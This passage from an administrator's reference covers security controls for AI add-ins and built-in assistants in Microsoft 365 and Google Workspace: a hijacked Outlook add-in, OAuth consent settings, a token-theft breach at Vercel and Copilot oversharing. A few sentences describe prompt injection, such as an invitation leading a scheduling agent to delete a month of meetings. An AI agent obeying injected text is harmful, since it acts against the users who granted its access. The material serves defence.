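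Koi, a security company that sells monitoring of add-ins and browser extensions, reconstructed what happened next. AgreeTo also had a Chrome extension with about 1,000 users, last updated in May 2023. By July 2024 the product's own domain had expired and users were asking in reviews whether the app was dead. Google removed the Chrome extension in February 2025, but Microsoft left the Outlook add-in in its store.

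After the developer's site on Vercel disappeared, any Vercel customer could claim its address. An attacker claimed it and put up four pages. The first looked like a Microsoft sign-in page and appeared inside Outlook when someone opened the add-in. The next asked for the password. A script then sent the victim's email address, password and IP address to the attacker through Telegram. The last page sent the victim to Microsoft's real sign-in page, so it all looked like an ordinary request to sign in again.

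The attacker did not have to submit anything to Microsoft. Nor did they have to persuade anyone to click a link in an email, so filters on incoming mail had nothing to detect. Blocking all of `vercel.app` would have cut off many legitimate sites.

Koi got into the attacker's poorly protected store of stolen data and found over 4,000 victims' details, including Microsoft passwords, card numbers and answers to banks' security questions. The attacker also ran at least 12 phishing kits that imitated other brands, and Koi did not publish a separate count for the add-in, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been caught through Outlook.

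Koi described AgreeTo as the first known malicious Outlook add-in found in use, and warned that the attacker could have used its existing permission to read victims' email silently. Microsoft reserves access to the whole mailbox for a higher permission level, so the attacker could probably have read only messages on which someone opened the add-in, but those could have included contracts or password resets.

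By 12 February 2026 Microsoft had removed AgreeTo from the store. Malwarebytes' *Outlook add-in goes rogue and steals 4,000 credentials and payment data* (2026) advised anyone who had used it since May 2023 to uninstall it, change their password and look for forwarding rules they had not created. Uninstalling alone would not have helped people whose passwords the attacker already had.

### What can change after approval

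Microsoft's rules already prohibited much of what happened. They require continued support for a product and forbid fake Microsoft sign-in pages. But the attacker replaced the code behind the address without changing the manifest Microsoft had approved. Microsoft acknowledges in its deployment guide that this code "can change at any time, which is the nature of web applications".

Whether an administrator gets another chance to decide depends on what changes:

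| What changes | Does the administrator have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Code at the add-in's web address | No |
| Manifest of an add-in from Microsoft's store | No, it updates when the user next starts the Office application |
| Manifest that an administrator uploaded | Yes, by uploading the new version |
| Agent submitted by the organisation's own developers through Copilot Studio | Yes, and the old version stays in use until then |

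Uploading Claude's manifest by hand would therefore give the company control over changes to the manifest, but not over the code that Anthropic serves.

The supplier of an AI add-in can change the model, rewrite the standing instructions sent with every request, or add tools, all without changing the manifest. These changes can introduce risks even when no attacker is behind them. For example, a routine upgrade might make an add-in better at summarising contracts but also more likely to follow instructions hidden in one. The operator of an MCP server can likewise change what a tool does while keeping its name and address the same.

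An ordinary app can become an AI tool after it has been approved. As of July 2025, according to Microsoft, developers could update existing apps to work with Copilot. If an administrator had already approved or installed such an app, the updated version started working with Copilot for its assigned users. An administrator who had approved a project-tracking app for people to use might therefore have made it available to Copilot without deciding to.

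### Proposed remedies

Koi recommended four changes to Microsoft, as The Hacker News reported:

- Review an add-in again when its address starts to return different content.
- Check that the developer still controls the domain.
- Remove or flag add-ins that have gone too long without an update.
- Show how many people have installed an add-in, so that others can judge the effect of an attack.

Reviewing changed content would have caught the fake sign-in page. But suppliers of web add-ins release new code often, so Microsoft would need a way to separate routine updates from suspicious ones. The domain check would need care too, because Vercel owned `vercel.app` throughout and only the customer using AgreeTo's subdomain changed. Microsoft's stricter rule for newer apps and agents, which bars domains outside the developer's control, would probably have excluded such an address from the start.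 A limit on the time since an add-in's last update would have flagged AgreeTo, but perhaps also some simple add-ins that still worked well.

Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had removed the add-in, taken steps to protect affected customers and would "continue to enhance our ability to proactively detect those behaviors". The statement did not commit Microsoft to any of Koi's four proposals. Malicious software has also reached Microsoft's separate store for Windows apps. *Microsoft Removes Four Malicious 2FA and AI Apps From Its Store* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in December that the four apps had posed as sign-in security tools and an AI image upscaler.

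None of Koi's proposals would reliably detect a change of model, but customers have some control over which models are used. Anthropic lets an organisation limit which models each role may use in Anthropic's add-ins. If the organisation sends requests through its own cloud account or gateway, the available models depend on that platform and how the administrator configures it. The administrator can then test a new model on the organisation's documents before offering it to the legal department.

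Organisations can also review their approved add-ins periodically and remove any that nobody uses or whose supplier has disappeared. Such a review could have found AgreeTo's expired domain about 19 months before Koi reported the attack.

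## Limiting what data a connected app may read or change

When an employee connects an outside service from a browser tab, the service's access depends on the scopes in its OAuth grant and on whether the organisation lets employees grant those scopes without approval.

### What an OAuth grant contains

A grant links an app, a user and the scopes the user agreed to. Once the user consents, Google or Microsoft can issue the app an access token, which the app sends with each request for data. According to Google, one access token can cover several services, and its scopes determine which ones. Access tokens expire quickly, so the app may also receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens.

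A refresh token lets a connected app keep working after the user has closed the browser. The user signs in with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, to approve the app, which then uses the token instead of asking the user to sign in again. A tool that summarises new contracts every Monday morning needs the token because nobody is there to sign in. But someone who steals a working token can also use it without the password or second factor.

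The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standard, warned in January 2025 that refresh tokens attract attackers because each one represents all the access a user has granted to an app. The standard requires an app that runs on a supplier's server to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token, so a thief normally needs the app's credentials too, although these may be on the same server. Apps that cannot store credentials securely, such as those running entirely in a browser, need another safeguard, such as rotation, in which every refresh produces a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real app both use the same token, one of them will present a cancelled copy. The server cannot tell which is the thief, so it revokes the current token and the user has to approve the app again.

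Token expiry gives less protection. Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months of inactivity, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), so a thief can keep a stolen one working by using it regularly. A password change cancels a refresh token that includes Gmail scopes, but a token for Drive alone may keep working.

### Permission levels in an add-in's manifest

Microsoft defines five permission levels that an add-in for Word, Excel or PowerPoint can request:

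| Level | What the add-in can do |
|---|---|
| `Restricted` | Store its own settings and check the current view, but not read or change the document |
| `ReadDocument` | Read the document and its properties |
| `ReadAllDocument` | Read further document data through an interface shared by several Office applications |
| `WriteDocument` | Write to the document, but not read it |
| `ReadWriteDocument` | Read and write, and respond to events such as a change of selection |

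Outlook has four levels, and each includes the ones before it, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Outlook add-in permissions*:

| Level | What the add-in can do |
|---|---|
| `Restricted` | Use functions that reveal nothing specific about the user or the message |
| `ReadItem` | Read the current message or appointment |
| `ReadWriteItem` | Change the current item, including its recipients and attachments |
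| `ReadWriteMailbox` | Find, create, move and send items anywhere in the mailbox |

These permission levels are coarse. An add-in that checks only the definitions in a contract needs the same `ReadDocument` level as one that reads every clause.

The manifest may also show only part of an add-in's access. Microsoft has turned off the older tokens that Outlook add-ins used to reach mailboxes in its cloud, and now recommends that add-ins needing a user's identity or delegated access get it through its current sign-in system. An add-in that does so can hold OAuth scopes as well as a manifest permission, so an administrator should check both.

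### Acting as the user or across the tenant

Microsoft Graph has two types of permissions. With a delegated permission, an app acts for a signed-in user and can access only what that user can access. With an application permission, the app acts under its own identity, with no user involved.

The difference is easy to miss because the same name can appear in both types. In Microsoft's example, an employee called Tom grants an app the delegated permission `Files.Read.All`, which lets the app read every file Tom can open. If an administrator grants the application permission with the same name, the app can read every file in the organisation. Tom's access no longer limits the app because it isn't acting for him.

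Users can approve many delegated permissions themselves if the organisation's policy allows it, but only an administrator can approve application permissions. For Microsoft Graph, this must be a global administrator or a privileged role administrator. Microsoft explains that application permissions suit backup and other background jobs that no single user could run. An AI tool that answers one employee's questions rarely needs them, so a supplier that requests them for such a tool should explain why.

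Microsoft offers narrower permissions for some data, with names ending in `Selected` or `AppFolder` instead of `All`. It also offers resource-specific consent, which can limit an app to one team or chat.

### Google's app settings

Google lets administrators decide how much Workspace data each outside app may reach. The controls are in the Admin console under Security > Access and data control > API controls. Google's undated help page describes four settings:

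| Setting | What the app can access |
|---|---|
| Trusted | All Google Workspace services, including restricted ones |
| Limited | Only unrestricted services |
| Specific Google data | Only the scopes the administrator has listed |
| Blocked | No Google data |

A Google service such as Gmail or Calendar is unrestricted until an administrator restricts it. After that, only apps with the Trusted or Specific Google data setting can use it. For Gmail, Drive and Chat, the administrator can instead restrict only the scopes Google classes as high-risk. That list is long and includes scopes that sound harmless, such as `drive.metadata.readonly`, which gives no access to file contents. Apps that open only the files a user selects can still work under this option.

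The Trusted setting is broad enough that trusting a scheduling app so it can use a restricted calendar service also removes the barrier to Gmail and Drive. The Specific Google data setting avoids this by letting an administrator list the scopes an app may use. For Grok's Drive connector, an administrator could list every scope except the optional one for changing files. The list must include the app's sign-in scopes, or users will not be able to log in. Another Google help page describes only Trusted, Limited and Blocked, so an administrator following it could overlook Specific Google data, the most precise setting.

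Most outside apps will have no setting at all. A separate control decides what happens when an employee tries to use one of these:

- By default, employees can sign in to any third-party app, and it can request any unrestricted data.
- The administrator can instead allow only apps that request a user's name, email address and profile picture, which is enough for "Sign in with Google".
- The strictest option refuses every app until an administrator has configured it, and also prevents employees from using their Google accounts to sign in to those apps.

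With the default settings, an employee can give an unknown AI service access to all their email and files. An administrator who restricts this access can let employees request an app, which then appears in a list for review. The decision applies to everyone in the requester's organisational unit, such as a department.

When an administrator restricts a service, Google revokes the tokens of any apps employees have already connected that the administrator has not marked as trusted, and those apps stop working. Administrators should therefore check the list of apps in use before restricting a service. The list shows each app's users and scopes, although a new app may take 24 to 48 hours to appear.

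### Microsoft's consent policies

In Microsoft 365, the equivalent controls are in Microsoft Entra, the service that manages users' identities and sign-ins. An app consent policy determines which requests a user may approve, based on conditions such as the permissions requested and whether Microsoft has verified the publisher. According to Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, a user may approve a request if it matches at least one set of inclusion conditions and no set of exclusion conditions.

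Organisations can write their own policy, turn user consent off or use one of Microsoft's built-in policies. The main ones for ordinary users are:

| Policy | What users can approve |
|---|---|
| `microsoft-user-default-legacy` | Any permission that does not require an administrator, for any app |
| `microsoft-user-default-low` | Permissions the organisation has classed as low-impact, for its own apps and those from verified publishers |
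| `microsoft-user-default-recommended` | Permissions that Microsoft currently considers suitable for user consent |
| `microsoft-user-default-allow-consent-apps` | Mail permissions for certain popular email apps |

If more than one policy applies to a user, approval under any of them is enough, even if another policy contains an exclusion. Adding a strict policy therefore has no effect unless the administrator also removes the permissive one.

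Microsoft has tightened its recommended policy three times since mid-2025. Until then, as Microsoft explained, a user could by default let an app into their mailbox without asking an administrator. Microsoft (2025) announced the first change in June of that year, for files and sites. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) followed in October, and Microsoft (2026) announced the third change in May. The permissions add up to 36 in the table in Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026):

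| Rollout | Data that now needs an administrator's approval | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2025 | All files and sites the user can open | 4 |
| October to November 2025 | Email, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings | 24 |
| June to July 2026 | Contacts, people and tasks | 8 |

These changes stop employees from granting much of the access that Google's default allows, but not all of it. `Mail.Send`, which lets an app send email as the user, is not among the 36, so employees may still be able to grant it. The changes also apply only to tenants that let Microsoft manage their consent settings, so an organisation that wrote a looser policy years ago still has it.

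Apps that a Microsoft customer's employees had already approved also keep working, whereas such apps stop working when a Google administrator restricts a service. The Microsoft customer therefore has to review old grants separately, and the rollout described later in this reference includes removing an app's access.

Microsoft makes an exception for several popular email apps, including Apple Mail, Thunderbird and Spark, which users can still approve. Entra identifies these apps by ID. Entra Diff's *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the IDs on Microsoft's page changed in August. The new values look like placeholders, and one matches a sample ID that Microsoft had used on the same page for a different service. Administrators should check an app's ID in their own tenant before copying it into a policy.

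### The queue for administrator approval

Employees who cannot approve an app need a way to request it. Microsoft's admin consent workflow lets them do this from the consent screen, but only after a global administrator turns the workflow on.

Microsoft's *Configure the admin consent workflow* (August 2026 version for its China cloud) describes how reviewers handle employees' requests for apps. The global administrator chooses the reviewers and sets the number of days before a request expires. When an employee requests an app, the reviewers receive an email if notifications are on. A reviewer can then grant consent or deny the request, and the employee is told the result.

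Reviewers can approve a request only if they also have a role that can consent to the requested permissions. Only a global administrator can approve a request that includes application permissions for Microsoft Graph. Reviewers cannot act on requests made before their appointment, so if the only reviewer leaves, a replacement cannot handle the existing queue, and employees may have to apply again.

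An administrator can consent to an app on behalf of every user, so one employee's request can give the whole company access to it. Administrators can prevent this by assigning the app to particular users or groups.

### A scheduler that asks for the mailbox

Suppose an employee wants to use an AI meeting scheduler that requests `Mail.ReadWrite`. This permission lets an app read, create, change and delete all of the employee's email. The supplier explains that the scheduler needs to know when people want to meet.

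The administrator should ask what the scheduler does with that access, because most of its work involves the calendar:

| What the scheduler has to do | Sufficient delegated permission | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| See when the employee is busy | `Calendars.ReadBasic` | Event descriptions and attachments, and all email |
| See calendars that colleagues have shared | `Calendars.Read.Shared` | Changes to any calendar, and all email |
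| Add, move and cancel meetings | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | All email |
| Find a proposed time in the text of an email | `Mail.Read` | Changes to email, and deletion |

If employees type their requests into the scheduler, `Calendars.ReadWrite` is probably enough, perhaps with access to shared calendars. If the scheduler has to find proposed times in messages, it needs `Mail.Read`, but it does not need permission to delete email. `Mail.ReadBasic` would not help, because it leaves out message bodies.

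The supplier could instead offer an Outlook add-in with the `ReadItem` permission level, which reads the message the employee has open without access to the rest of the mailbox. The employee would have to open the message and start the add-in, so this would not suit a scheduler that works overnight.

The company may not be able to narrow an app's access itself, because the supplier decides which scopes the app requests, and an app designed around `Mail.ReadWrite` may fail without it. In Google Workspace, the administrator can list only the calendar scopes under Specific Google data and test whether a scheduling app still works. If it doesn't, the company can ask the supplier for a narrower version or choose another product.

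### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

In April 2026 an attacker used an AI tool's OAuth token to get into Vercel, the web hosting company AgreeTo had used. The two incidents were unrelated. Both companies published notices on 19 April, and Vercel kept updating its notice until October (Vercel, 2026).

The tool came from Context.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company launched AI Office Suite in June 2025 as a separate consumer product for building documents, presentations and spreadsheets with agents. Users could let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

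According to Trend Micro, the attack on Context.ai began in about February 2026 with an infection by Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other credentials. Neither company mentioned the infection in its notice. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the environment and the consumer product.

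By then the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai said it learned this only in April, from information Vercel provided and its own further investigation. Shutting down the product's servers would not have cancelled the copied tokens, because Google decides whether a Google Workspace token is valid.

The attacker used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel described the next steps:

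1. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account gave the attacker access to the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there the attacker reached one of Vercel's internal environments.
4. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that applications read when they run.

Environment variables often contain passwords and keys for databases and other services. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker obtained only unmarked variables. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials and warned that deleting a Vercel project would not be enough, since a stolen key could still give access to the customer's other systems.

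The first step is the least clear because neither company explained how the attacker got control of an account from an OAuth token, which normally gives access only to data. If the grant included Gmail, the attacker could have looked for password resets or sign-in links, but neither notice lists the scopes.

Vercel at first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It also found some compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident. Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that the attacker had not tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October. Vercel also published the ID of Context.ai's app so that other Google Workspace administrators could look for it, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

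Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the attacker did not need to get past multi-factor authentication because the token was valid. He compared the case with the 2025 Salesloft-Drift breach, in which attackers stole tokens from one supplier and used them to enter hundreds of customers' systems.

### Which setting would have stopped it

Context.ai said Vercel's OAuth settings appeared to have let the employee grant such broad access. That fits Google's default for apps nobody has configured, but Vercel did not say which settings it used.

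The simplest remedy would have been to let unconfigured apps request only the basic information needed for sign-in. The employee could still have created a Context.ai account, but Google would have refused the app's request for wider access. Blocking all unconfigured apps would also have worked, but employees could not have used Google to sign in to other services until an administrator had configured each one.

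If, at any time before the attack, Vercel had restricted Gmail, Drive and the other services that held company data, Google would also have revoked the tokens of apps Vercel had not trusted, including an existing one for Context.ai.

None of these settings would have helped if an administrator had reviewed Context.ai's app and marked it as "Trusted", because the theft took place on Context.ai's systems, where Vercel's settings had no effect. Choosing "Specific Google data" instead would have limited what the stolen token could reach. Access to a few services would have given the attacker less to work with than "Allow All".

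A Microsoft customer might have had the same problem. AI Office Suite appeared in June 2025, a month before Microsoft began to require approval for access to all of a user's files and several months before it did so for email. An employee who connected a similar tool in those first weeks could have given it access to both without approval, and the tool would have kept that access after the requirements changed.

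### What scopes cannot express

The name of a Microsoft Graph permission has up to three parts: a resource, an operation and a constraint. In `Calendars.Read.Shared`, the resource is calendars, the operation is reading, and the constraint extends the permission to shared calendars. No part of the name describes a purpose. A scheduler with `Mail.Read` can look for a proposed meeting time or collect every message about planned redundancies. Google's scopes don't describe a purpose either.

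This matters less for conventional software, because its developer decides in advance which data the program will request and when. A customer can judge the purpose from the product and expect it to stay roughly the same until the next update. An agent chooses its actions as it works, partly based on text it reads. If the scheduler is an agent with `Calendars.ReadWrite`, it can add Thursday's meeting, but a prompt injection in an invitation could also cause it to delete every meeting that month. Both requests would pass Microsoft's checks of the token, the scope and the employee's own access.

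Narrow scopes limit the harm an agent can do, since an agent with access only to the calendar cannot read or delete email. But useful agents often need several scopes, and scopes do not control how an agent combines the access they grant. An employee might grant one agent `Mail.Read` and `Mail.Send` so that it can answer routine questions from suppliers. Neither scope limits the agent to replying to the person who asked, or stops it from copying a confidential price from one supplier's email into a reply to another.

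## Settings and file permissions for built-in assistants

Controls on installation and consent do little to limit Copilot or Gemini, which come with the suite and use the access each employee already has. For Copilot, the closest step to an approval is assigning someone a paid licence, which lets Copilot search every company file that person can open. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, put the number of paid licences at over 30 million, or about 6.75% of Microsoft 365 users.

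Administrators can limit a built-in assistant by changing which files people can open, hiding files from search, or switching off some of the assistant's features.

### Oversharing

Minasyan (2025), writing for Microsoft, says internal oversharing occurs when employees can access more information than their jobs require, and attributes most of it to how organisations configure access.

Suppose a company's HR department created a SharePoint site for its 2021 pay review and needed to share the salary spreadsheet with twelve managers. HR gave access to "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that contains all staff, rather than adding the managers individually, and then emailed them a link. Nobody else knew about the site, so the mistake went unnoticed for five years.

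In 2026 an employee preparing for an appraisal asks Copilot what people in similar jobs earn:

1. Copilot searches the company's files for salary information under the employee's identity.
2. The search service checks permissions and finds that the employee belongs to the group HR chose.
3. The spreadsheet appears in the search results.
4. Copilot gives the relevant text to the model, which writes an answer containing colleagues' pay.

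Every permission check worked as designed. The employee could already have found the spreadsheet by searching SharePoint for the right words, but had no reason to try. With Copilot, an ordinary question about pay was enough to find it. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives a similar example, in which a marketing specialist asks about budgets and gets an answer from a site whose owner had never set proper permissions because few people knew the site existed.

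*How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025), from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a handbook and blog for administrators, says that Delve, an Office app that predates Copilot, also brought sensitive documents to users' attention. It attributes this to careless permissions, usually set for a whole site. Redmond writes that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and companies relied on obscurity for security.

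These are experienced practitioners' judgements, not measurements of how many companies overshare or how many files are affected. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in its account, because it sells both Copilot and tools for correcting permissions. An organisation can get better evidence by examining its own tenant.

### Permission reports and site access reviews

Microsoft's main tools for this are in the SharePoint Advanced Management package. Administrators get the features that support Copilot once their organisation assigns at least one Copilot licence, according to Microsoft (2026).

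In April, *Microsoft 365 Copilot readiness and resiliency with SharePoint and M365 Backup/Archive* (Mani, 2026) described two reports. One lists individual items across the tenant that are open to "Everyone" or "Everyone except external users", which should include any salary spreadsheet shared that way. The other, due by June, lists every site that a chosen user or group can access. An administrator could run it for a new employee to see how much company material Copilot could search on that person's behalf.

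According to EPC Group, a consultancy that sells permissions clean-up, activity reports go back only 28 days and the report on "Everyone except external users" lists only the top 100 sites. An activity report would therefore miss a group that HR added in 2021, and a large company might need the item-level report to find a small site.

A report shows who has access, but an administrator may not know who needs it. In a site access review, the administrator asks the site's owner or site administrators to check who should have access. HR can then replace the all-staff group with the twelve managers, which stops other employees from opening the spreadsheet and stops Copilot from reading it for them. The review depends on someone answering, and after five years the person who created the site may have left.

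In November 2026 Microsoft made its SharePoint Admin Agent generally available. An administrator can ask it to "Find overshared sites in my tenant" and get a prioritised list to review. It can also list inactive sites and sites without an owner, which would help find an abandoned pay-review site. Someone still has to decide who should have access to each site.

Other tools show which sites AI is already using. Agent Access Insights, generally available since April, shows how much agent traffic each SharePoint site and employee's OneDrive receives. Mani also announced a heatmap that would show the sensitivity of the content agents were reading, with a private preview planned for May.

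### Hiding a site and restricting access to it

Reviewing thousands of sites takes time, so Microsoft offers controls that reduce exposure in the meantime:

| Control | What it restricts | What employees can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of up to 100 sites | Their own files, files shared directly with them, recently used files and files from sites they visit often |
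| Restricted Content Discovery | Keeps chosen sites out of company-wide search and Copilot | Files they open directly, if they have permission |
| Restricted Access Control | Limits a site to members of chosen groups | Items they have permission to open, if they belong to a chosen group |

Restricted SharePoint Search takes effect within an hour, according to Microsoft, but also reduces what people without Copilot can find. Its list of allowed sites is limited to 100 entries, but it can cover more than 100 sites because a hub site, which links related sites, counts as one entry together with all its associated sites. An administrator who approves an HR hub therefore has to check every associated site, or a salary spreadsheet on one of them may become searchable.

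Companies can no longer start using Restricted SharePoint Search. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) set 31 July 2026 as the last day for turning it on and 31 January 2027 as the date it stops working. Microsoft will not convert existing lists, and warns that restricted content may become discoverable if administrators do nothing. Restricted SharePoint Search starts with every site excluded, whereas administrators have to apply its replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, to each site they want to hide. A company that switches could therefore expose a site it doesn't know about. Berry (2026) points out in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* that the change may also require another licence.

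To apply Restricted Content Discovery, an administrator opens Active sites in the SharePoint admin center, selects the site and turns on "Restrict content from Microsoft 365 Copilot" under Settings. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, as of May 2026, explains its limits:

- It does not change permissions, so an employee with a link to the salary spreadsheet can still open it.
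- It does not affect searches that start within the site.
- Copilot can still summarise a document that the employee has open in Word.
- It does not apply to OneDrive, so it would not hide a copy of the spreadsheet that a manager had saved there and shared widely.
- On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change may take over a week to appear in search and Copilot.

Until July 2026, a file from a hidden site could still appear in an employee's search results and in Copilot if the employee had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would close this gap and remove Copilot buttons and AI menus from hidden sites. In *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), Microsoft 365 for IT Pros expected little practical effect because the gap had been a corner case.

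Restricted Access Control gives stronger protection because it changes who can open the files. Microsoft explains that to open a file, an employee must belong to one of the groups chosen for the site and also have permission for that file. If HR chose a group containing only the twelve managers, everyone else would immediately lose access, even with a link and even though the all-staff group remained in the site's permissions. The restriction also applies to Copilot. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that the restriction would apply to search results too, so people outside the group would not see the files there.

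For the salary spreadsheet, Restricted Access Control is therefore the better temporary measure. Restricted Content Discovery better suits a site that many people legitimately use but whose permissions nobody has checked yet.

Administrators can let the people who run a site manage both controls, provided those people give a reason for each change. They know the content best, but they may also have caused the oversharing. The audit log records when someone turns Restricted Content Discovery on or off and the reason they gave.

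### Google's switches for Gemini

Google lets administrators turn Gemini on or off for the whole organisation, a department or a group, and the group's setting takes priority, as it does for Marketplace apps. Several switches cover different parts of the product:

| Switch | What turning it off does | What it leaves on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in a Workspace service, such as Gmail or Drive | Removes Gemini's features and side panel from that service | Questions about that service's data from another service |
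| Gemini app | Stops employees from using the separate Gemini app | AI features inside Workspace services |
| Workspace apps in Gemini | Stops the Gemini app from fetching more data from Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other services | Existing chats that used such data |

Turning Gemini off for Drive removes one place to ask questions but does not protect the files. Google explains that a user can still ask Gemini about a Drive file from Gmail. Google lists the Drive switch for its Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus editions and some education products, but not for its Business editions. Lireo's *Google Workspace Admins May Need to Contact Google Support*, an undated account by one administrator, describes having to ask Google's support staff to make the options for turning off Gemini appear in the console.

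The third switch, under Generative AI > Gemini app in the Admin console, can have side effects. According to Google, if a prompt needs several services and one is unavailable, Gemini carries out none of the requested actions. For example, an employee who asks for a calendar event and a reminder gets neither if Tasks is off.

All these switches apply to people rather than files. Turning Gemini off for the HR department would stop HR staff from using it, but a salesperson could still ask Gemini about a salary spreadsheet that HR had shared with the whole company. To prevent that, HR has to change who can open the spreadsheet.

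### Features that arrived switched on

Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026), a checklist from a small trade site, described four defaults that changed in September 2026:

| Feature | Default | Where administrators change it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic notes in Google Meet for meetings of three or more people | On for Business Standard and Business Plus, off for Enterprise Standard and Plus | Apps > Google Workspace > Google Meet > Gemini settings > Automatic note-taking |
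| Gemini's connectors to other companies' tools | On for users with Gemini | Apps > Google Workspace > Gemini for Workspace > Third-Party Connectors |
| Google Pics, an image app | On | Apps > Google Workspace > Drive and Docs > Google Pics |
| Windows desktop version of Gemini | On for users who have the Gemini app | Generative AI > Gemini app > Service status |

Users can override the note-taking default and start notes themselves, so a company that wants no AI notes at all has to use Google's separate control over whether people may take them.

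Connectors have the largest effect on company data. Google (2026) announced on 15 September that Gemini in Workspace could use MCP to work directly with Asana, Atlassian Rovo, HubSpot, Intuit Mailchimp, Intuit QuickBooks, Monday and Salesforce. For example, an employee writing to a customer in Gmail could ask Gemini about that customer's Salesforce record. These services hold sales, accounting and project data that the company may never have kept in Google Drive.

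These connectors work in the opposite direction from ChatGPT's Google Drive app, because Gemini requests data from the outside service. Google's *Support access to Workspace Integrations* stated in May 2026 that API controls could not restrict these connections, and that users could keep using an integration even after an administrator changed the app from "Trusted" to "Blocked". Administrators had to use the Marketplace settings instead.

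According to Google's September announcement, administrators manage the new links on the Third-Party Connectors page. An administrator who previously blocked Asana under API controls should therefore check both that page and the Marketplace settings. Some integrations also need a helper app in the outside service, so that service's administrator may also be able to refuse the integration. Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automated workflows, has its own control for connector steps, which Google's *Allow or block Workspace Connectors steps* describes as a limited preview.

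Microsoft made a similar change to Copilot in SharePoint, which adds AI features to SharePoint sites. During the preview, administrators could exclude chosen sites or the whole tenant with PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. *Microsoft plans to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites* (Asböck, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft would stop honouring those exclusions after 1 November. A company that had excluded its HR site, for example, would have to exclude it again using the site's AI settings or Restricted Content Discovery.

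### The dispute over defaults

Vendors argue that a feature should be useful without preparation. Google (2026) introduced its new note-taking settings to help people remember to take notes when the notes are most valuable. If the feature were off by default, it would benefit only people whose administrators had found the setting. Microsoft similarly argues for giving Copilot broad access, warning that hiding too many sites can make its answers inaccurate or incomplete.

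Administrators who object want to decide before data is exposed, because a later change may not undo the exposure. HR can correct the permissions on the salary spreadsheet, but employees will remember what they read. Similarly, chats that used Google Workspace data remain available after an administrator turns that access off. Another complaint is about notice. According to Asböck, by 27 September Microsoft had mentioned the end of the SharePoint exclusions only in its documentation.

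The administrators' case is strongest for features that record conversations or access new data, such as automatic notes and connectors. It is weaker for a feature that rewrites a paragraph the employee has selected, because the employee can easily see and undo a bad result.

Google's defaults for meeting notes are hard to defend on this basis. The feature is off by default for Enterprise Standard and Plus customers, who are more likely to have staff following product announcements, but on for Business Standard and Plus customers, who are less likely to have anyone checking before note-taking begins. Defaults for agents can also be permissive. When an administrator adds an agent under Google's *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users*, the preselected option is "Trusted", which lets the agent request all Workspace data.

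Microsoft has treated outside apps more strictly than its own assistant. Under its recommended consent policy, outside apps need an administrator's approval to read all of an employee's files, while Copilot can search the same files as soon as the employee has a licence. Microsoft already stores those files under contract, so using Copilot requires less new trust in a supplier than using an outside app. But that does not help with oversharing, because either company's assistant can show an employee a salary spreadsheet that was shared too widely.

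In July, before releasing a feature that copies screenshots of slides and charts into meeting notes, Google (2026) let administrators choose whether to allow it. This gives a company time to consult its legal or HR staff before the first screenshot, if an administrator sees the announcement.

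## Sensitivity labels and data-loss prevention

File permissions determine who can open a file, but an organisation may also want to limit what software does with files that people are allowed to open. For example, it might let managers read a salary spreadsheet but not let Copilot summarise it for them. The main tools for this are sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", and data-loss prevention (DLP) rules, both of which are older than AI assistants.

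### How classic DLP works

A classic DLP rule has a condition and an action. The condition describes the content to look for, and the action takes effect when someone tries to copy, upload or send it. In Purview, Microsoft's set of data-protection tools, many conditions use a sensitive information type, which defines a kind of data such as passport or payment card numbers.

The software finds card numbers by looking for a run of digits of the right length and then applying the Luhn check, which card issuers build into their numbers to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes, and changing any one digit makes it fail. A definition can also require a word such as "expires" nearby,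 which reduces false alarms from order numbers.

A label is a simpler condition because the rule only has to read it, but an employee must first apply it by hand or Purview must apply it automatically. According to Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a monthly digest by Albert Hoitingh, Microsoft was raising the limit on automatic labelling in November to 500,000 SharePoint and OneDrive files per tenant per day. At that rate, a company with 20 million unlabelled files would need at least 40 days to label them all.

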